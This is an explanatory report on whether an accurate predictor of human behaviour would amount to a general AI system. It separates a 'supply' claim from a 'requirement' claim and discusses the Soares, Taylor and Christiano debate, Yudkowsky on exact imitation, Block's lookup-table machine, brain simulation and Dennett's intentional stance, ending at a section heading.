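# Whether an accurate predictor of human behaviour would itself be a general AI system

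## What the claim says and what its terms mean

Researchers in AI safety, the field that studies how to keep advanced AI systems from doing harm, have proposed many designs that include a computer model of how people behave or judge. One doubt about such designs is that a good enough model of people might already have to be a general AI system. People reason, plan and draw on wide knowledge, so a program that could predict anything a person might do would seem to need those abilities itself. How far this holds depends on how accurate the predictions have to be, what they are about, and what they will be used for.

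A mathematician goes to her office on most weekdays. Given a record of her last two hundred weekdays and a calendar of public holidays, a program of perhaps a dozen lines could predict quite well whether she will go in tomorrow, and it would need no mathematical ability. Predicting the proof she will write there that same morning seems to require much of her own ability. To put a high probability on the right text, a program would have to come up with the proof or something equivalent, and if the problem is open, there is no existing proof to look up.

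### Terms

In this report, a *predictor* is a system that takes a description of a person's situation and returns probabilities for what the person will do next. *Human model* is a broader term for any part of an AI system that represents how people behave, judge or choose. An email filter that has learned which messages its owner deletes contains a small human model. So does a program that marks essays roughly as a teacher would, though few people would call its marks predictions.

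In this report, a *general AI system*, or AGI (artificial general intelligence), means a system that can do about the whole range of cognitive tasks that a capable person can do. Researchers dispute the definition. In *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence*, Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues (2026) sort the competing versions by whether the system must already be able to do the tasks or only be able to learn them, and by whether the tasks are all possible tasks, those that people can do, or just the important ones. The definition used here is closest to one they quote from Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, about a system able to do "pretty much any cognitive task that humans can do". They object that human ability is narrow and only looks general to humans. Magnus Carlsen, they argue, may be the best chess player in history, yet it is not especially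 hard to write a program that beats him. This is a fair objection to the word "general", but it matters less here because human ability is the natural standard for a system that predicts people.

The answer depends on the definition, though. OpenAI's charter defines AGI as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work. A predictor that only returns probabilities is not autonomous, so that definition excludes it for an uninteresting reason, however good its predictions are. Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter measure intelligence by the ability to achieve goals across all computable environments. People fall far short of that, so predicting them could hardly require it.

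The remaining term is *AI-complete*. Mallery (1988), in *Thinking About Foreign Policy*, a study of AI models of political decisions, credits the term to the computer scientist Fanya Montalvo and says it describes a problem as hard as the central problem of AI, making computers as intelligent as people. Montalvo modelled it on "NP-complete", from the mathematical theory of how hard problems are for computers. NP is the class of problems whose proposed solutions a computer can check quickly. A problem in NP is NP-complete if one can translate every other NP problem into it, so that a fast method for solving it would give a fast method for them all.

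Some later definitions keep only part of that idea. The *AI-complete* entry in the Jargon File, a long-running glossary of programmers' slang, applies the term to problems whose solution presupposes human-level intelligence. Its examples are seeing and handling language as well as a human does. These look like separable modules, but every attempt at them up to 2003 had failed because of the background knowledge they seemed to need. The *AI-complete* page on LessWrong, a forum where many AI safety researchers write, gives a stronger condition, that solving the problem must be equivalent to creating AGI. This report uses the stronger sense from here on, so an AI-complete problem is one whose solution would both require general intelligence and provide it.

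The label "AI-complete" has usually been a guess about how difficult a problem is, although Yampolskiy, in *AI-Complete, AI-Hard, or AI-Easy*, and a few others have tried to define it formally. Machine translation was a standard example for years. Large language models, which learn from very large amounts of text how to continue a passage, now translate well. One could conclude that translation was never AI-complete, or point out that these models can also do many other things, which is roughly what one would expect if it were.

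The label "AI-complete" applies only to the full solution of a problem. Mallery called natural language AI-complete but still expected steadily better partial systems along the way, with human assistants rewriting less and less of the text into a form the machine could parse. Similarly, even if fully predicting human behaviour is AI-complete, many partial predictors could still be useful.

### Two claims in one

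Anyone who calls the prediction of people AI-complete is making two claims, and they need separate arguments.

The *supply claim* is that someone with a sufficiently accurate predictor of a person could use it to do whatever that person can do. For example, the user describes a situation in which a colleague gives a mathematician a problem on Monday and she circulates a write-up on Friday, then asks the predictor for the text of the write-up. The predictor returns probabilities over possible texts. The user samples one, reads it, and samples another if it is no good. This method does not depend on how the predictor works inside. Yampolskiy relies on a similar step in arguing that the Turing test is AI-complete. In that test, a judge puts questions to a hidden respondent and tries to tell whether it is human. Yampolskiy argues that any problem people can solve can be included as a question,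 with the solution as the expected answer.

A faithful predictor reproduces the mathematician's failures along with her successes. If she solves problems of this kind one time in twenty, about one draw in twenty will contain a solution, so the user will need twenty draws on average and some way of recognising the good one. The predictor also gives the user nothing the mathematician couldn't produce herself, except to the extent that a computer can run faster than she thinks or run many copies at once. But AGI, as defined above, requires only a capable person's range, so the supply claim looks hard to deny for a predictor that covers enough situations in enough detail.

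The *requirement claim* is that nobody could build such a predictor without first solving general intelligence. It covers every possible method of construction, so a single method that did not require this would refute it. Mallery gives two reasons for caution. First, the expert systems of the 1980s, which held hundreds or thousands of hand-written rules about a speciality, reproduced the outward behaviour of experts without solving problems the way experts do. Second, he warns that a model of political decisions may reproduce the outcomes in the historical record through factors and processes quite different from the real ones. Matching what a person does is therefore weak evidence of matching how she does it. But expert systems worked only in narrow parts of a subject and failed abruptly outside them, so they leave open whether any shortcut exists for the whole of a person's behaviour.

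Either claim could be true without the other. Suppose engineers could scan the mathematician's brain and run a copy of it on a computer, while understanding very little about why it works. The copy could do everything she can, but its makers would not have solved general intelligence in any ordinary sense of "solved". Now suppose a predictor could only answer whether she would accept a given proof as correct. It might need much of her mathematical understanding to get difficult cases right, but it would not write proofs. A user could give it candidate proofs until one passed. This search would in practice never end without a good source of candidates.

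The word "first" in the requirement claim suggests that researchers would have to develop general intelligence as a separate project and then apply it to prediction. A weaker version of the claim is that general intelligence would emerge while they were building the predictor, perhaps without anyone having planned it. The weaker version is enough for most purposes in AI safety, because they depend on what the finished system can do.

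### What "accurate" leaves open

Nobody can assess either claim without specifying what "sufficiently accurate" means. The phrase leaves at least four things open, and the office and the proof differ in more than one of them.

*Scope* is the range of people and situations over which the predictor has to be accurate. A predictor of one player's chess moves could be excellent and still be useless for anything else. Yampolskiy excludes chess from the AI-complete problems for much the same reason, because a starting position on a standard board can hold too little information to encode an arbitrary question. If the predictor must also cover what the player says when a friend asks for advice about a divorce or a nephew asks why the sky is blue, then anything the player knows may matter, and both claims become much more plausible. Wide scope also makes accuracy harder to establish. Mallery observes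 that AI systems in general are usually validated by comparing their outputs with known cases, and that this becomes less effective as the domain grows, because the possible cases multiply far beyond what anyone can try. A statement that a predictor is accurate about people in general is therefore always partly an extrapolation from the people and situations tested.

The *grain* of a prediction is how finely it describes behaviour. "She will work on number theory today" is coarse, and a glance at her publications would support it. A prediction of the exact words of her proof is very fine. The supply claim needs fine grain, because a user cannot do the mathematician's job with only a forecast that she will do it. Coarse predictions can also be hard to make. A prediction of whether she will accept a colleague's new proof is as coarse as possible, since the answer is yes or no, but in a hard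 case the only reliable way to make it may be to check the proof.

*Time horizon* is how far ahead the prediction reaches. A predictor that sees each line of the proof as she writes it, and has only to predict the next one, can often use her work. Once she has set up an induction, for example, the next few lines are often routine, and a program with a good memory for how proofs go will predict them well. The requirement claim is far stronger for a predictor that has to produce the whole proof from the statement of the problem, because it has none of her lines to work from. (A user can get whole proofs from a next-line predictor by feeding its own lines back to it, but then its mistakes are fed back as well.) Predicting her work ten years ahead is difficult for reasons that have little to do with her intelligence, since what she will be working on by then depends on grants, illness, and which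 of her students turn out to be good. Failing to predict that far ahead would not show that the predictor lacked general intelligence, because a highly intelligent person who knew her well would fail too.

The *tolerated error* is how often and how badly the predictor may be wrong. Suppose the mathematician is awake for sixteen hours and has the decisive idea of her proof during ten minutes of them. A predictor that was wrong only about those ten minutes would be right for about 99 per cent of her waking day, but it would miss the one part that the argument from intelligence is about. So a high average score over all of a person's behaviour lends little support to the supply claim, because the predictor must be accurate when the person is thinking hard.

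Small errors also add up over a long piece of work. Suppose a proof has 200 steps, all of which must be right, and that errors at different steps are independent, which is a simplification. A predictor that gets each step right with probability 0.99 then produces a sound proof with probability 0.99 to the power of 200, or about 0.13. At 0.999 per step, the probability is about 0.82. Two predictors could therefore score almost the same on a step-by-step test, even though one usually fails at the mathematician's task and the other usually succeeds.

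A tolerance of zero is too strict. No colleague, however able, could predict her proof word for word, and she might well word it differently herself if she wrote it again. A predictor that never erred would therefore need more than general intelligence as defined above. The requirement claim is probably true of such a predictor, but this would have little practical bearing, because it is hard to think of a use that needs one. The interesting cases are predictors that fall well short of perfection but are accurate enough for a specific purpose.

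### Why safety researchers care

AI safety research usually aims to get a powerful system to do what people want, even though nobody can write down what they want in full. Many proposals therefore contain a human model. Kumar and Garrabrant's *Thoughts on Human Models* identifies one in the basic setup of several leading approaches, including debate and value learning. In debate, AI systems argue opposite sides before a human judge. In value learning, a system infers what people value from evidence such as their choices. A team might hope to build and test the human model first, then use it to steer a more powerful system. This plan assumes that the model is easy to build and harmless. If a model accurate enough to do the steering is already a general AI system, the team would have to build a general AI system without the safeguard the model was meant to provide.

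If the requirement claim holds, the team cannot have the model before AGI arrives. If only the supply claim holds, the team may get the model earlier but must guard it as it would an AGI, since anyone who obtains it can put it to work. Both problems depend on how accurate the model has to be for the design. Guessing which of two short answers a user will prefer takes only a coarse prediction over a short horizon, although the questions may be about anything. Replacing a week of an expert's thinking with a prediction of the expert's conclusion is much closer to predicting the mathematician's proof.

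## The argument that predicting people takes general intelligence

Arguments that predicting people takes general intelligence usually start from cases like the mathematician's proof. One can set the reasoning out in four premises:

1. People solve open-ended problems. These can come from any subject, and nobody has written the answers down in advance.
2. What people do often depends on the solutions they find.
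3. A predictor that is accurate about those actions must therefore produce the solutions.
4. A system that can produce the solutions on demand has the ability to solve the problems.

A predictor that was accurate about everything people do would then have the full range of human problem-solving ability, and so would be an AGI. This is the supply claim. The requirement claim does not follow from the four premises, because they concern only what a finished predictor can do, not how anyone could build it.

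### How strong the premises are

Few people would dispute that people solve open-ended problems, but the abilities a predictor needs depend on whom it predicts. To predict one mathematician, it has to cover only what she can do, and she may know nothing about contract law or roofing. A predictor of everyone would need the combined skills of surgeons, roofers and tax lawyers, which no single person has. Predicting people in general therefore takes more than AGI in this report's sense, while predicting one specialist at her speciality takes less.

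How much people's actions depend on the solutions to problems (premise 2) varies with their skill at solving them. Suppose a student answers 90 per cent of the questions correctly in an exam with four options per question. A predictor that can solve the questions will guess her choice correctly 90 per cent of the time, while one that knows nothing of the subject will manage about 25 per cent. If a weaker student is right 30 per cent of the time and spreads his mistakes evenly over the wrong answers, being able to solve the questions raises the predictor's score only from 25 to 30 per cent. If his mistakes follow a pattern, say because he always forgets to carry a digit, a predictor can do much better, but it needs to do the sum his way, which takes some arithmetic as well as a model of his error.

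Whether an accurate predictor must produce the solutions (premise 3) depends partly on the form of its output. Some predictors might only return a probability for a complete text that the user supplies. Such a predictor writes nothing itself, so the user would face the same practically endless search as with one that only judges proofs. Language models work differently. They return probabilities for the next word, or part of a word, given the text so far. The probability of a whole text w₁ … wₙ is then the product

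P(w₁) × P(w₂ | w₁) × … × P(wₙ | w₁ … wₙ₋₁).

A user can draw the first word from these probabilities, add it to the text, draw the second, and repeat until the text ends. This produces each possible text with the probability the predictor assigns to it, so any predictor of this form can be used to write text.

The premise also depends on how large the predictor's errors are compared with the person's chance of success. Let q be the probability that the mathematician writes a correct proof, and suppose the total probability the predictor assigns to correct proofs is off by at most d. Each draw from the predictor is then a correct proof with probability at least q − d. If the problem is fairly easy for her, with q = 0.8 and d = 0.05, at least three draws in four will be correct on average. If the problem is hard, with q = 0.05, a predictor with the same error might never write a correct proof.

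Premise 4, that producing solutions on demand amounts to having the ability, is nearly true by definition if AGI is defined by what a system can do. But "on demand" means that the predictor must answer the user's own problem, which the mathematician may never meet in real life. A predictor fitted to her actual days could be accurate about every problem she does meet and still be unreliable on the user's. The user must also describe the imaginary situation in a form the predictor accepts. If it needs a full recording of her previous month, nobody can provide one for a month that did not happen. The supply claim therefore holds only if the predictor stays accurate in situations people invent for it.

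### Whether the predictor has to plan

Nate Soares, an AI safety researcher, supplied the missing premise about construction in the mid-2010s, and his colleague Jessica Taylor paraphrased his argument in a discussion. Soares was responding to a proposal for "act-based" systems by Paul Christiano, another safety researcher. Such a system has no long-term goal of its own. It takes the actions its user would approve of, or would take, so it has to predict the user.

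The user is a consequentialist, which in this field means anything that chooses actions for their expected results. The term is unrelated here to the ethical theory of the same name. *User:IssaRice/AI safety/Possibility of act-based agents*, a personal wiki page that collects passages from the debate, quotes the view that a predictor of a person in a room must contain "some kind of consequentialist machinery". It might, for example, model the person as an approximately rational agent. Soares went further and argued, against his critics, that whoever builds the predictor probably has to understand consequentialist reasoning beforehand.

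In Taylor's paraphrase, Soares begins by asking why a predictor of a person making plans would work. One possible reason is that it has learned a physical model of the person and simulates her. Solomonoff induction, an idealised method that weighs every program that could have generated the data, could work this way, but this would take far too much computation for any practical system.

The other possibility is that the predictor infers the person's goal and then uses its own planning ability to predict how she would pursue it. To predict how a traveller will get from Leeds to Vienna, it might infer that she wants to arrive cheaply by Friday and then plan the trip itself. Anyone who wants to rely on such a predictor needs some understanding of how its planning works. But planning still raises unsolved theoretical problems, including some in decision theory, the study of how to choose rationally.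 The predictor would seem to need answers to some of the same questions.

Taylor also asked Soares about computer vision, where neural networks learn to recognise objects from examples. She came away thinking that vision was the easier problem because it needs no long chain of thought. A network with a fixed number of layers can therefore do it, and people do it with something similar. She added that planning towards the wrong goal is much more dangerous than misidentifying an object. This danger is a reason for care, but it does not make planning harder to learn.

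One participant, who had argued the point with Soares before, was not persuaded and gave several replies. The first was that a predictor could use an approximate model of how the person thinks, far short of a model of her whole brain. The participant thought such a model would approximately predict most of their own behaviour. This reply contradicts Soares's assumption that a predictor must either simulate the physics or plan for itself. It also limits premise 2, because it implies that most of what people do does not depend on solving anything difficult. That is surely right about going to the office, but the reply does not help with the proof, which is what the supply claim was about.

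The second reply was that a system could learn to plan without anyone building a planning procedure into it or understanding the one it learned. The participant pointed out that people themselves plan with neural networks. This reply is compatible with all four numbered premises and contradicts only Soares's added claim that the builders must understand planning first.

The participant also argued that a system does not need hand-made planning faculties to predict planners, just as it does not need hand-made weather faculties to predict the weather. This objection is also aimed at Soares's addition. It would be a poor objection to premise 3, because the weather does no intellectual work that someone could use a forecast to reproduce.

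Taylor answered by suggesting that when people face a hard question, they use quick pattern recognition to choose a line of thought, follow it, and then choose the next one the same way. A predictor has to make similar choices. If a person answers a complicated mathematical question by breaking it into parts, the predictor may have to do the same, and if it picks unhelpful parts, it will waste computation or need a huge amount of hardware. Once it chooses well enough to predict the person's answer, its planning is at least as competent as the person's, even if its intermediate steps are completely different.

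She thought this was clear when the person thinks for two weeks, but less clear when the person thinks for one minute, since quick pattern recognition may then be enough. She also partly accepted the comparison with weather, because very good forecasts might need some primitive planning, such as deciding to simulate the clouds over an important region in more detail. But she expected primitive planning to mostly be enough for weather and not for predicting someone who does original research for more than an hour.

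Christiano agreed with most of the argument. In his version, deciding what to think about next is an important part of how people handle hard problems of every kind, and these decisions are loosely consequentialist. It is unclear which prediction problems need this and which could be solved by a brute-force search for a good predictor. He repeated a rule of thumb, tentatively attributed to someone else, that one can directly train a system to do anything a person can do in a tenth of a second. A designer who says a scheme "just" needs a predictor of intelligent agents may therefore not have made the problem simpler. If the designer leaves planning out, a search for accurate predictors will probably find one that plans in a way nobody understands. Christiano disagreed with Soares about what safety researchers should work on as a result.

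By the end of the discussion, the sceptical participant had accepted Taylor's account of how people choose their thoughts, and her conclusion that a good enough predictor would be a competent planner. Taylor accepted that a system could probably acquire planning ability in training without anyone understanding how it worked inside, and said they did not really disagree on this point. She was still concerned that people might need to understand planning to train a *safe* predictor, since one that was only partly accurate could be dangerous. She added that she was trying to put the argument in its strongest form and was not completely convinced by it.

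It remained unclear whether training would find good planning methods unaided. A system that plans with a bad decision theory has difficulty predicting someone who is writing a paper on decision theory. One participant suggested that training would correct this, because any predictor with a bad theory has a close variant with a better one, and the training data will favour the variant because it makes better predictions. The difficulty is the number of possible predictors, which is 2ᴺ if they can differ in N yes-or-no respects. When N is 20, a method that picks among complete predictors needs over a million candidates, while a method that tries one change at a time has only 20 changes to consider. The suggestion is therefore more plausible for training that improves a predictor in small steps, which is roughly how neural networks learn.

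### Exact imitation

Eliezer Yudkowsky has argued that imitating a person exactly would take *more* intelligence than the person has. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which he co-founded and where Soares and Taylor also worked, published the argument in 2018 with Christiano's replies between the paragraphs. Yudkowsky was criticising a later proposal of Christiano's, which in outline is to train a system to imitate a person thinking for up to a day, combine many copies into something more capable, train a new system to imitate the combination, and repeat. Yudkowsky found it very attractive that an exact imitation of a trustworthy person would be exactly as trustworthy as the person, but he doubted that anyone could achieve exact imitation without first having an extremely powerful AI.

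Yudkowsky argued that it would be easier to build a program that could beat Shusaku, a nineteenth-century Japanese Go master, than one that imitated his play so well that a scholar could not tell the difference. He also argued that although people are much more intelligent than pocket calculators, nobody can imitate one without pencil and paper, because the imitator needs all the calculator's abilities in addition to their own. By the same reasoning, an AI that passed a strict Turing test would probably have to be more intelligent than any human on Earth. Eli, a reader who posted a summary of the exchange, called exact imitation "a very AI complete task". That understates the claim, because in Yudkowsky's view a merely human-level system could not do it.

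The calculator example supports only the weaker claim that an imitator must have the original's abilities. Yudkowsky himself limits this to abilities that a person could display to someone else in the time the test lasts. A second calculator of the same model imitates the first perfectly and has no further abilities. A person needs extra resources to imitate a calculator only because people do arithmetic so differently. How much more an imitator needs therefore depends on how far its workings differ from the original's, and an exact copy of a brain would need nothing more.

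Imitating the Go player Shusaku is difficult for two reasons. Some of his moves followed from his strength, and a program would need comparable strength to reproduce them. Others came from habit or his mood that day, and to predict these a program needs information about him. Only a limited number of his games survive, and if they contain no hint of which of two equally good moves he preferred, skill at Go won't reveal it. So imitating Shusaku may be harder than beating him largely because the evidence is missing, which would not show that an imitator has to be more intelligent than he was. Programs trained on large numbers of human games could show how this works out in practice.

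Fooling the scholar in the example also takes less than predicting Shusaku. The program only needs a move that Shusaku might have played, while a predictor has to put a high probability on the move he did play. Prediction can be much harder. Yudkowsky later pointed out, in connection with language models, that a person can easily multiply two large prime numbers and write down the product followed by the primes. To predict the primes after seeing only the product, a predictor has to factor it, which no known computer method can do if the primes are large enough.

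A critic answered with a version of rock-paper-scissors in which you see your opponent's move in advance, but encrypted. Perfect play requires breaking the encryption, and in that sense the game is harder than proving Fermat's last theorem. But a player who ignores the encrypted message still wins a third of the time. The extreme difficulty of perfect prediction therefore implies very little about a predictor with an ordinary score.

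In his answers in the MIRI document, Christiano did not dispute that an exact imitator would be very capable. He "totally" agreed that exact imitation is harder to achieve than superior capability, so he did not intend to rely on it. He wanted imitations that would be much less capable than the original and would make mistakes "all over the place", together with other safeguards to stop them from pursuing harmful ends.

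Yudkowsky had expected this sort of move and thought it would not go far enough. He considered imitations of people with an IQ of 90 who think for one day. If these imitations are specific enough to be generally intelligent, and to stay well-intentioned when someone combines them into a strange sort of bureaucracy, he thought the system producing them would still be a very powerful AGI. It would have to be able to think about whole systems loosely like such people. He gave no calculation for this argument, which is weaker than the one about exact imitation. It applies to imitations of whole, generally intelligent people, so it does not cover a predictor with a narrower task.

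Yudkowsky also observes that an imitation can be inexact in different ways. Its outputs could differ from the person's by some measured distance between strings of symbols, it could behave exactly like Christiano with five IQ points fewer, or it could be required only to be indistinguishable from the original to a human judge. Yudkowsky was asking which of these would keep the imitation safe, but the distinction matters equally for the supply claim. An imitation of the mathematician with five IQ points fewer might hardly ever reproduce one of her sentences yet still do most of her work. Another might reproduce 99 per cent of the symbols in her proof but reverse one inequality, so that the proof fails. How closely an imitation matches her words is therefore a poor guide to whether it has her ability.

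A predictor's accuracy is also hard to check. Suppose a predictor gives a one-in-a-million probability to some harmful message that the person would never send. The messages she might send then share a millionth less probability. Each time she writes something, the odds in favour of this predictor over a faithful one are multiplied by 0.999999. By Yudkowsky's calculation, a million samples of her behaviour reduce the odds only by a factor of e, about 2.7, and it takes about seven million to reach odds of a thousand to one against the predictor. In his set-up, each sample is a day of a person's thinking. Christiano replied that, under plausible assumptions, a fixed number of samples per bad predictor should be enough, but he called this a tricky mathematical problem and did not give a method. If Yudkowsky is right about ordinary comparison, a predictor could be wrong in rare but important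 cases and still pass any test that a normal research budget allows.

### What each claim still needs

The supply claim mostly holds once the condition about invented situations is added. Over long horizons, however, accurate prediction can take more than the intelligence of the person being predicted. Suppose a chemist designs an experiment on Monday, gets the result on Wednesday, and acts on it on Thursday. To predict on Monday what she will do on Thursday, a predictor may have to predict the result, which the chemist can't do herself, or she would not need the experiment.

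But a user who wants the researcher's work done can ask which experiment she would run, run it, enter the result, and ask what she would do next. The predictor then only has to be accurate about her thinking between one observation and the next. Someone who works with pencil and paper may think for two weeks between observations, and Taylor's argument applies in full to that period.

The requirement claim has less support. Its strong form says that researchers must understand general intelligence before they can build the predictor, and neither side in the Soares–Taylor discussion was still defending that by the end. Later experience has mostly gone against it. Training large language models to predict text has given them some ability to plan and to work through problems in several steps, although nobody wrote a planning procedure into them. Developers usually train the strongest models further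 with rewards for correct answers, so this is not clean evidence about prediction alone. Still, nobody had to settle the open questions of decision theory first.

A predictor can also handle long thinking by predicting it one step at a time, a possibility that Taylor's contrast between a minute and two weeks leaves out. People write down many of their intermediate steps in notebooks, drafts and worked solutions. A system trained on these records can learn to predict the next step from the steps so far, and each step may take a person less than a minute. It then works through a long piece of reasoning by adding each predicted step to its input and predicting what a person would write next.

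In a reply to Yudkowsky's remarks on language models, one commenter distinguished between a system that thinks in order to predict what a person will say and a system that does its useful thinking *by* predicting what a person would say. The second kind copies steps that work for people, and the steps work for the system for the same reasons. It still has to choose which step comes next, so Taylor's conclusion that an accurate predictor is a competent planner also applies to it. Its builders can use written examples instead of a theory of planning, but they need enough examples and a low error rate at each step.

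That leaves the weaker form of the requirement claim, that general intelligence would emerge unplanned. In the comments on *some reasons why a predictor wants to be a consequentialist*, a LessWrong post, an objector complained that the post's examples all assume an advanced agent shut in a box and told to make its predictions match reality. The usual way to make a predictor is to fit a model to past observations and extrapolate it to new ones, which doesn't start with an agent. The reply was that the best-fitting model is itself likely to be a consequentialist, because consequentialists are general in a way that collections of rules of thumb are not.

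How much generality helps depends on what the model has to fit. A planner would have no advantage over a few simple rules in predicting the mathematician's attendance at the office. But a collection of rules for predicting everything people write when they are thinking hard would have to be enormous, and it would fail on each new problem its rules did not cover. Training that rewards accuracy on such material is therefore likely to produce something that can solve problems, but the requirement claim is that this outcome is unavoidable. Proving that claim would require ruling out every predictor that becomes accurate by other means, such as storing the answers in advance or copying a brain one cell at a time.

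## Thought experiments about predictors that do not reason

Philosophers have imagined machines that store every answer in advance and machines that copy a brain particle by particle, usually to argue about what intelligence is. The requirement claim would be false if such a machine could match everything a person does without any general reasoning, and if people could build it without understanding reasoning.

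### A table of every conversation

The best-known example comes from the philosopher Ned Block, in *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981). Block wanted to show that behaviour alone, however sensible, cannot prove that a machine is intelligent. He imagined an hour-long typed Turing test. Two people can type only a finite number of conversations in that time, so a very large team of programmers could in principle list every one in which the second party replies sensibly. To keep the replies consistent, the team writes what Block's Aunt Bertha might say.

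When the judge types a sentence, the machine finds the listed conversations that begin with it, picks one at random, and types its second sentence. After each further sentence from the judge, the machine picks at random from the conversations that match everything typed so far and types the next sentence, until the hour ends. It would pass the test, but Block thought it had "the intelligence of a toaster", because the programmers had done all the thinking.

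Block's lookup-table machine gives sensible replies, which is easier than predicting what a particular person would say. But Block adds that its programmers could use a psychological theory to work out exactly how one person, his example being Aunt Bertha, would reply. If they stored several possible replies to each conversation, with a probability for each reply, the table would be a predictor.

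The table would be enormous even for a short exchange. Block discusses an estimate by the psychologist George Miller that English has about 10³⁰ grammatical sentences of 20 words. The usual estimate of about five bits of information per English word gives the same number, since 20 words then carry 100 bits and 2¹⁰⁰ is about 10³⁰. A table covering one 20-word question therefore needs about 10³⁰ entries. If each reply takes up 100 bits, and a cubic centimetre of storage holds a trillion bits, the table fills a cube 46 kilometres on each side. A second question multiplies the number of entries by 10³⁰, and the table then fills a ball more than sixty times as wide as Neptune's orbit.

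The figures Block considers give 10¹⁵⁰⁰ hour-long conversations, far more than the number of particles in the universe. He replied that this didn't matter because he was arguing about the concept of intelligence, so the machine only had to be logically possible.

In *The Turing Test as Interactive Proof* (2007), the computer scientist Stuart Shieber accepted that point and asked how long a conversation a table could cover if it had to fit in the actual universe. He assumed that storing one bit takes at least a cube one Planck length (about 10⁻³⁵ metres) on each side. Denser storage would take so much energy that the region would collapse into a black hole. The universe can then hold fewer than 10²⁰⁰ bits. A table that covers n bits of questions needs about 2ⁿ entries, so n can be at most about 670, which is roughly 140 words, or less than a minute of talk. Even if the universe could hold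 10¹²⁰⁰ bits, the limit would rise only to about 800 words.

A later calculation in *There Can Be No Turing-Test–Passing Memorizing Machines* (Shieber, 2014) also allows for the time signals take to cross the store, which reduces the limit to about 27 seconds. A machine with a one-mile radius that stored a trillion bits per cubic centimetre would reach its limit after 5.6 seconds.

Making the table incomplete hardly helps. A table that covers only one in a million of the possible questions needs a million times fewer entries, but for the same storage this allows questions only 20 bits, or four words, longer. Shieber also showed that a judge can detect poor coverage by sampling. If a machine can handle less than half of all possible tests, the probability that it does well on at least three quarters of k tests drawn at random is below e^(−k/16), which is about 1 in 500 for 100 tests and 1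 in 10²⁷ for 1,000. The argument requires random draws from the whole range, because a judge who asks only common questions might pass a much smaller table.

Even with unlimited storage, someone would have to fill the table. Block compares his machine to a man who plays brilliant chess against two grandmasters at once by copying each one's moves against the other. The man needs no skill because the grandmasters supply it, and the machine's replies must have a source too. The computer scientist Drew McDermott considers two possible sources in *On The Claim That A Table-Lookup Program Could Pass The Turing Test* (2013). If actors imagine every reply in advance, in his view the judge is talking to the actors, with a delay. If a computer model of a human mind generates the replies, the builders had that model before they had the table.

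The lookup table is a poor counterexample to the claim that accurate prediction requires general intelligence, because each way of filling the table uses general intelligence that already exists. Block pointed out that such a machine could also arise by cosmic accident and would be no more intelligent for that, but nobody could rely on such an accident to build a predictor.

The table does fit the supply claim. If it covered the mathematician's replies instead of Aunt Bertha's, a user could type in a problem and read off her proof, as long as the exchange was short enough to be in the table. The earlier definition of AGI depends only on which tasks a system can do, so producing the proof would count toward it even if Block is right that looking up a proof takes no intelligence.

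### Simulating a brain

Towards the end of his paper, Block describes another machine, whose size doesn't grow exponentially with the length of the conversation. It starts with the position, velocity and charge of every particle in your body. It then computes how they move as light from the screen reaches your eyes, and continues until your fingers type a reply. Block concedes that computers may never be able to do this, and suggests that a machine that tracked neurons instead would be closer to feasible. Either machine could simulate a decade with much the same apparatus as an hour, because it solves the same equations repeatedly. Shieber's limit on tables therefore doesn't apply.

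The builders would need the laws that govern particles or neurons, an extremely detailed scan of one person, and a huge computer. As with the copied brain described earlier, they would not need to know how people reason. If such a machine is possible, the requirement claim is false as stated. The weaker claim that general intelligence would emerge unplanned still holds, because the finished simulation can do whatever the mathematician can.

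A user could get a proof from the simulation by showing the simulated mathematician a problem, running the simulation for two simulated weeks, and reading what she has written. The same physical laws apply whatever appears on her desk, so the simulation stays accurate even though the real mathematician never saw this problem. It therefore meets the condition that a predictor must stay accurate in situations people invent for it. It needs a record of her state at only one moment, and the user can make up everything that happens to her afterwards.

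A single run of the simulation shows only one thing the simulated person might do. McDermott notes that a person taking a Turing test is affected by what she senses in the room as well as by what the judge types, so he requires only that a model end up in a state the person might reasonably have reached. To get probabilities, a user could run the simulation many times with small random variations. If the simulated person found a proof in 30 of 100 runs, the user would estimate her chance of success at 30 per cent. The user would also have 30 proofs, because the simulation has to attempt the proof to produce the forecast.

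Whether the simulation itself reasons is disputed. Block thought it arguably did not, since computing how your particles move while you do philosophy is not the same as doing philosophy. He imagined a robot copy of you with a tiny man inside who reads only Chinese and has a manual describing your psychology. When someone asks the robot to name its favourite philosopher, the man works out that you would make the sound "Heraclitus", but he understands neither the question nor the answer. Block called this part of his case incomplete, and Shieber reports that Block later said it went too far. The supply claim does not depend on whether the simulation reasons.

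### Predicting from beliefs and goals

People usually predict one another with far less information than a brain scan would provide. They work out what someone believes and wants, and predict that the person will do what makes sense given those beliefs and desires. The philosopher Daniel Dennett called this method the *intentional stance*. In *Intentional Systems* (1971), he defined an intentional system as one whose behaviour people can at least sometimes explain and predict by ascribing beliefs and desires to it. One of his examples was a chess computer. An opponent could in principle predict its moves by tracing its physical workings, but that would take enormous labour, and it is better to assume that the computer will play well.

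Dennett contrasted this method with prediction from physics alone. *The intentional stance*, a course page at Lancaster University, describes his imagined Martians, who see only particles where we see brokers and buildings. They can calculate the closing figure of the Dow Jones share index days in advance without supposing that anyone believes anything. Dennett held that they would still miss what physically different events have in common. For instance, a broker can place the same order by telephone or by letter. The particles move quite differently in each case, but anyone who knows what she wants can predict the sale either way.

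Philosophers disagree about whether the beliefs in such predictions really exist. In *True Believers*, Dennett says one side treats a belief like a virus, which a person either has or hasn't got, while the other treats having a belief more like having style, which depends partly on interpretation. In *Real Patterns* (1991), he compares centres of gravity with the centre of the smallest sphere that would contain every sock he has ever lost. Centres of gravity belong in science because they are good abstractions, but the sock centre probably doesn't. Prediction requires only that talk of beliefs and goals works.

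How well a person's goals predict her behaviour depends on how specific the prediction is. Suppose a chess grandmaster has 35 legal moves and only one of them wins. An observer who knows that she wants to win, but knows little about chess, can predict that she will study the board, avoid giving away her queen, not offer a draw, and play the winning move if she finds it. But he cannot tell which move that is unless he finds it himself. If ten of the moves look equally good to him, he can only give each a probability of one in ten. A stronger player who sees the winning move can make a much better prediction from the same facts about her goals.

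Even a beginner can predict a chess player's move when the best one is obvious, such as recapturing a queen. The observer's own skill matters most when the player has to think hard. Soares's practical predictor, which infers a goal and then does its own planning, would need the same skill.

Dennett's method looks easy partly because the people who use it already have general intelligence. Suppose a woman in a meeting sees a message that her son's school has called, and a colleague predicts that she will step outside. He needs to know almost nothing about her, but he needs to know why schools call parents, that parents worry, and that people leave a meeting to make private calls. A program that predicted people in this way across all of ordinary life would need similar background knowledge. A program for a narrow setting could work with much less, just as one can predict a thermostat by supposing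 that it "wants" the room to be at 20 degrees.

### Predictors of practical size

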